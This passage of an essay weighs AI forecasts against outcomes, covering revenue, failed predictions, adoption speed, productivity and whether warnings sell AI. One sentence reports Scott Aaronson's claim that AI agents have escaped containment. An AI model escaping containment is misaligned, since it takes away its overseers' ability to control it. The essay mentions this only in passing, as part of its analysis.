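Todd has an interest in the result, since he argued in March 2025 that AI matching human abilities by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics accused him of falling for hype. He reports his own mistakes, though, including a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. His comparison also mostly covers test scores and sales, which are easy to measure. It shows that forecasters underestimated AI in these areas, but not that any particular advertisement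 was accurate.

Revenue is better evidence of demand than a test score, because customers have to pay. The figures in the table are annualised, which usually means that a company multiplies its latest month by twelve. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, report that Anthropic's actual revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than 14 times as much as a year earlier. That is a rate of

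$16.3 billion × 2 = $32.6 billion

a year, so the company's sales must have roughly doubled by September to reach Todd's $65 billion. In the same six months it made a net loss of $80.7 billion, almost five times its revenue. The forecasters were wrong about how much people would buy, but sales at this rate do not yet show that selling AI is profitable.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, accuses sceptics of changing the test whenever AI passes it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment and AI solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened. His complaint is a fair criticism of people who said AI could never do these things, but it doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who were arguing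 about deployment and allowed for the possibility that AI would learn to improve itself.

### Promises that failed or came late

Company leaders and famous researchers have also made forecasts that failed. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that grades prominent predictions about AI, had settled five of the 11 predictions it lists by 4 September 2026.

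| Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists will be obsolete (Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher) | 2021 | Missed |
| AI will write 90 percent of code (Dario Amodei, Anthropic) | 2025 | Missed |
| AI will be smarter than any human (Elon Musk) | End of 2025 | Missed |
| AI agents will join the workforce (Sam Altman, OpenAI) | 2025 | Missed |
| AI will win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Came true |

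The forecast that came true was about a test with clear rules, on which Google DeepMind's system scored 35 points out of 42. Three of the four that failed were about AI changing how people work. The sample is very small, and the website chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably bolder than most. It also grades by the deadline, so a prediction that comes true six months late counts as a complete miss. Todd's rule, which allows company leaders up to three times as long, would be more lenient.

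Altman hedged his forecast, writing at the start of 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Soon afterwards, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, such as filling out online forms and booking restaurants. He later promised, "We're going to be able to do that, no question." The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Didn't Transform Our Lives in 2025* (2025) used both predictions to show how far the year had fallen short.

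Some programmers were already using agents in 2025, so whether the first half of Altman's forecast came true depends on what counts as joining the workforce. The second half is easier to check, since nearly nine in ten executives surveyed that winter by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on productivity.

Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that AI would soon read scans better than radiologists, and he said hospitals should stop training radiologists. His mistake was to draw a conclusion about employment directly from a claim about what AI could do. Even a program that reads scans perfectly would do only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes advising other doctors and carrying out procedures.

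### How quickly people took it up

Claims that AI is spreading unusually fast are well supported. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a nationally representative survey in which 39.4 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's launch, nearly double the share who had taken up personal computers three years after they appeared. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) adds that the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two, and that electricity took more than 30 years to spread from American cities to farms.

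These comparisons are somewhat skewed in AI's favor. A family that wanted a computer in the early 1980s had to spend a large sum, and electricity companies had to run wires to every farm. Most people can try a chatbot free on a phone they already own, because smartphones and internet access had gradually spread before ChatGPT existed.

People also use AI for only a small part of their work. Todd reports that AI assisted 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, which was more than the 4 percent most forecasters had expected. About 40 percent of American employees said they used AI at work that year. If they did all of the AI-assisted tasks, and everyone had about the same number of tasks, AI helped with

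0.057 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 0.14

or about one in seven of the tasks they did. Trial spread faster than earlier technologies, and faster than forecasters predicted, but AI had reached only a small share of the work itself.

The speed of AI adoption also varies by industry. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60 percent of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, computers or money to adopt AI. The report cites a forecast that self-driving vehicles will still be limited in 2030 because of public resistance, infrastructure and regulation. Narayanan also uses self-driving cars as an example of slow change.

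### Productivity and jobs

Claims about the economy have the least support so far. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI had not yet had large effects on gross domestic product (GDP) or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters had expected. Surveys of firms are consistent with this. Only 2 percent of American firms in Bonney and colleagues' study had cut staff because of AI.

The lack of a large effect does not show that there is none. Suppose AI makes each of the 5.7 percent of tasks it assists a quarter faster (an invented figure). The whole economy would then save

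0.057 × 0.25 ≈ 1.4 percent

of its working time. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT's launch, that is about half a percentage point a year. American productivity growth can change by more than a point from one year to the next for other reasons, so economists could easily miss it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two interpretations of AI's delayed effect on productivity. People who expect slow diffusion say that regulation, legal liability, management and infrastructure will slow AI's adoption however capable it becomes. Those who expect rapid diffusion reply that electricity took decades to produce measurable productivity gains and still transformed the economy, and that future AI systems might remove obstacles by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. Weak productivity figures in 2026 are compatible with both views.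 A large rise in productivity in the next few years would support rapid diffusion, while another decade of small effects would support the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Critics can overstate the economic evidence too. The notes to a radio interview with Bender and Hanna, Techtonic's *Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"* (2025), quote a magazine article that said AI was "not exactly making workers more productive". The article was about Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, which put the saving at about 3 percent of users' time. That is more than a typical year's productivity growth in a rich country, although non-users saved nothing and only 3 to 7 percent of the gain reached users' pay. Taking the middle of that range, pay rose by about

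0.03 × 0.05 = 0.15 percent

which is far too little for a worker to notice.

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow thinks workers should worry less about whether AI can do their jobs than about whether a salesman can convince their boss that it can. Doctorow (2026), in *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI*, describes the AI boom as a speculative bubble built on that sales pitch. On this view, workers can lose their jobs even if the pitch is false. Bender adds that AI gives managers a useful excuse for layoffs they already wanted, so firms that blame AI for job cuts may be exaggerating its role. The 2 percent figure suggests that few bosses had acted on the pitch so far, or at least that few admitted it.

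### Do warnings of danger sell AI?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, argued in 2021 that alarmed critics can advertise the technology they attack. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers claim, explains his term "criti-hype" as criticism that depends on a technology's hype and adds to it. For example, a critic who warns that an app will control people's minds has accepted the seller's claim about the app's power.

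Vinsel's argument also concerns where critics direct their attention. The paper contrasts "wishful worries" about an imagined technology with the "actual agonies" that existing products cause. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, for example, treated emotion-reading software mainly as a tool for mass manipulation, until campaigners shifted the focus to the harm it was already doing. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which Vinsel complains that researchers who denounce harmful technology often go on to study fashionable products that few people use yet.

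Some of the people who warn about AI also sell it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, called on laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) lists this letter among the events that spread both fear and hype, and quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking for global licensing of AI as a "superdangerous, superhigh-potential technology". Bender and Hanna say that people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to solve every problem both believe it is powerful and inevitable, but expect different outcomes.

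A warning can be true even if it helps sales. A drug company profits when people fear a disease, for example, but the disease may still be deadly. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a reply to Doctorow's recent book, praises his account of who controls AI but objects that he treats that account as evidence that catastrophic risk is imaginary.

Warnings can also have a legal purpose. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the company's filing for its stock market listing said it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. A company that hides a known risk from investors can be sued, so Anthropic had reason to include the warning even if it put buyers off. Some investors may have read it as a promise of growth, but we can't tell from the share sale how many did.

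Evidence about the public suggests that warnings about AI are a poor way to promote it. Margalit and Raviv found that reading experts' negative comments reduced support for AI in government. Americans' concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the letter and much other alarming news. The share who had used ChatGPT still nearly doubled by early 2025, so the fears did not stop people from trying it. They did not make AI a leading political issue either. Hashim and colleagues report a poll before the November 2026 midterm elections in which fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote.

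Warnings about jobs might work better on employers, who could save money by replacing staff. But in Merritt and colleagues' experiment, managers who watched evidence that AI was taking over jobs became less willing to adopt it. They saw a neutral summary of research, not a sales pitch promising savings, and the people who buy AI for a whole company are usually more senior than most of the managers in the study. The experiment therefore counts against Doctorow's account only for middle managers.

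A direct test would give randomly chosen people the same AI tool with a warning from its maker, a boast about its abilities or neither, then record who uses it and who pays. If Vinsel is right, the warning should make the tool seem more powerful. It could also make people trust the company less, and sales would depend on which effect was larger. The test would need to measure purchases as well as interest, because the AI label on Choi and colleagues' balanced car reviews raised enquiries but cut purchases.
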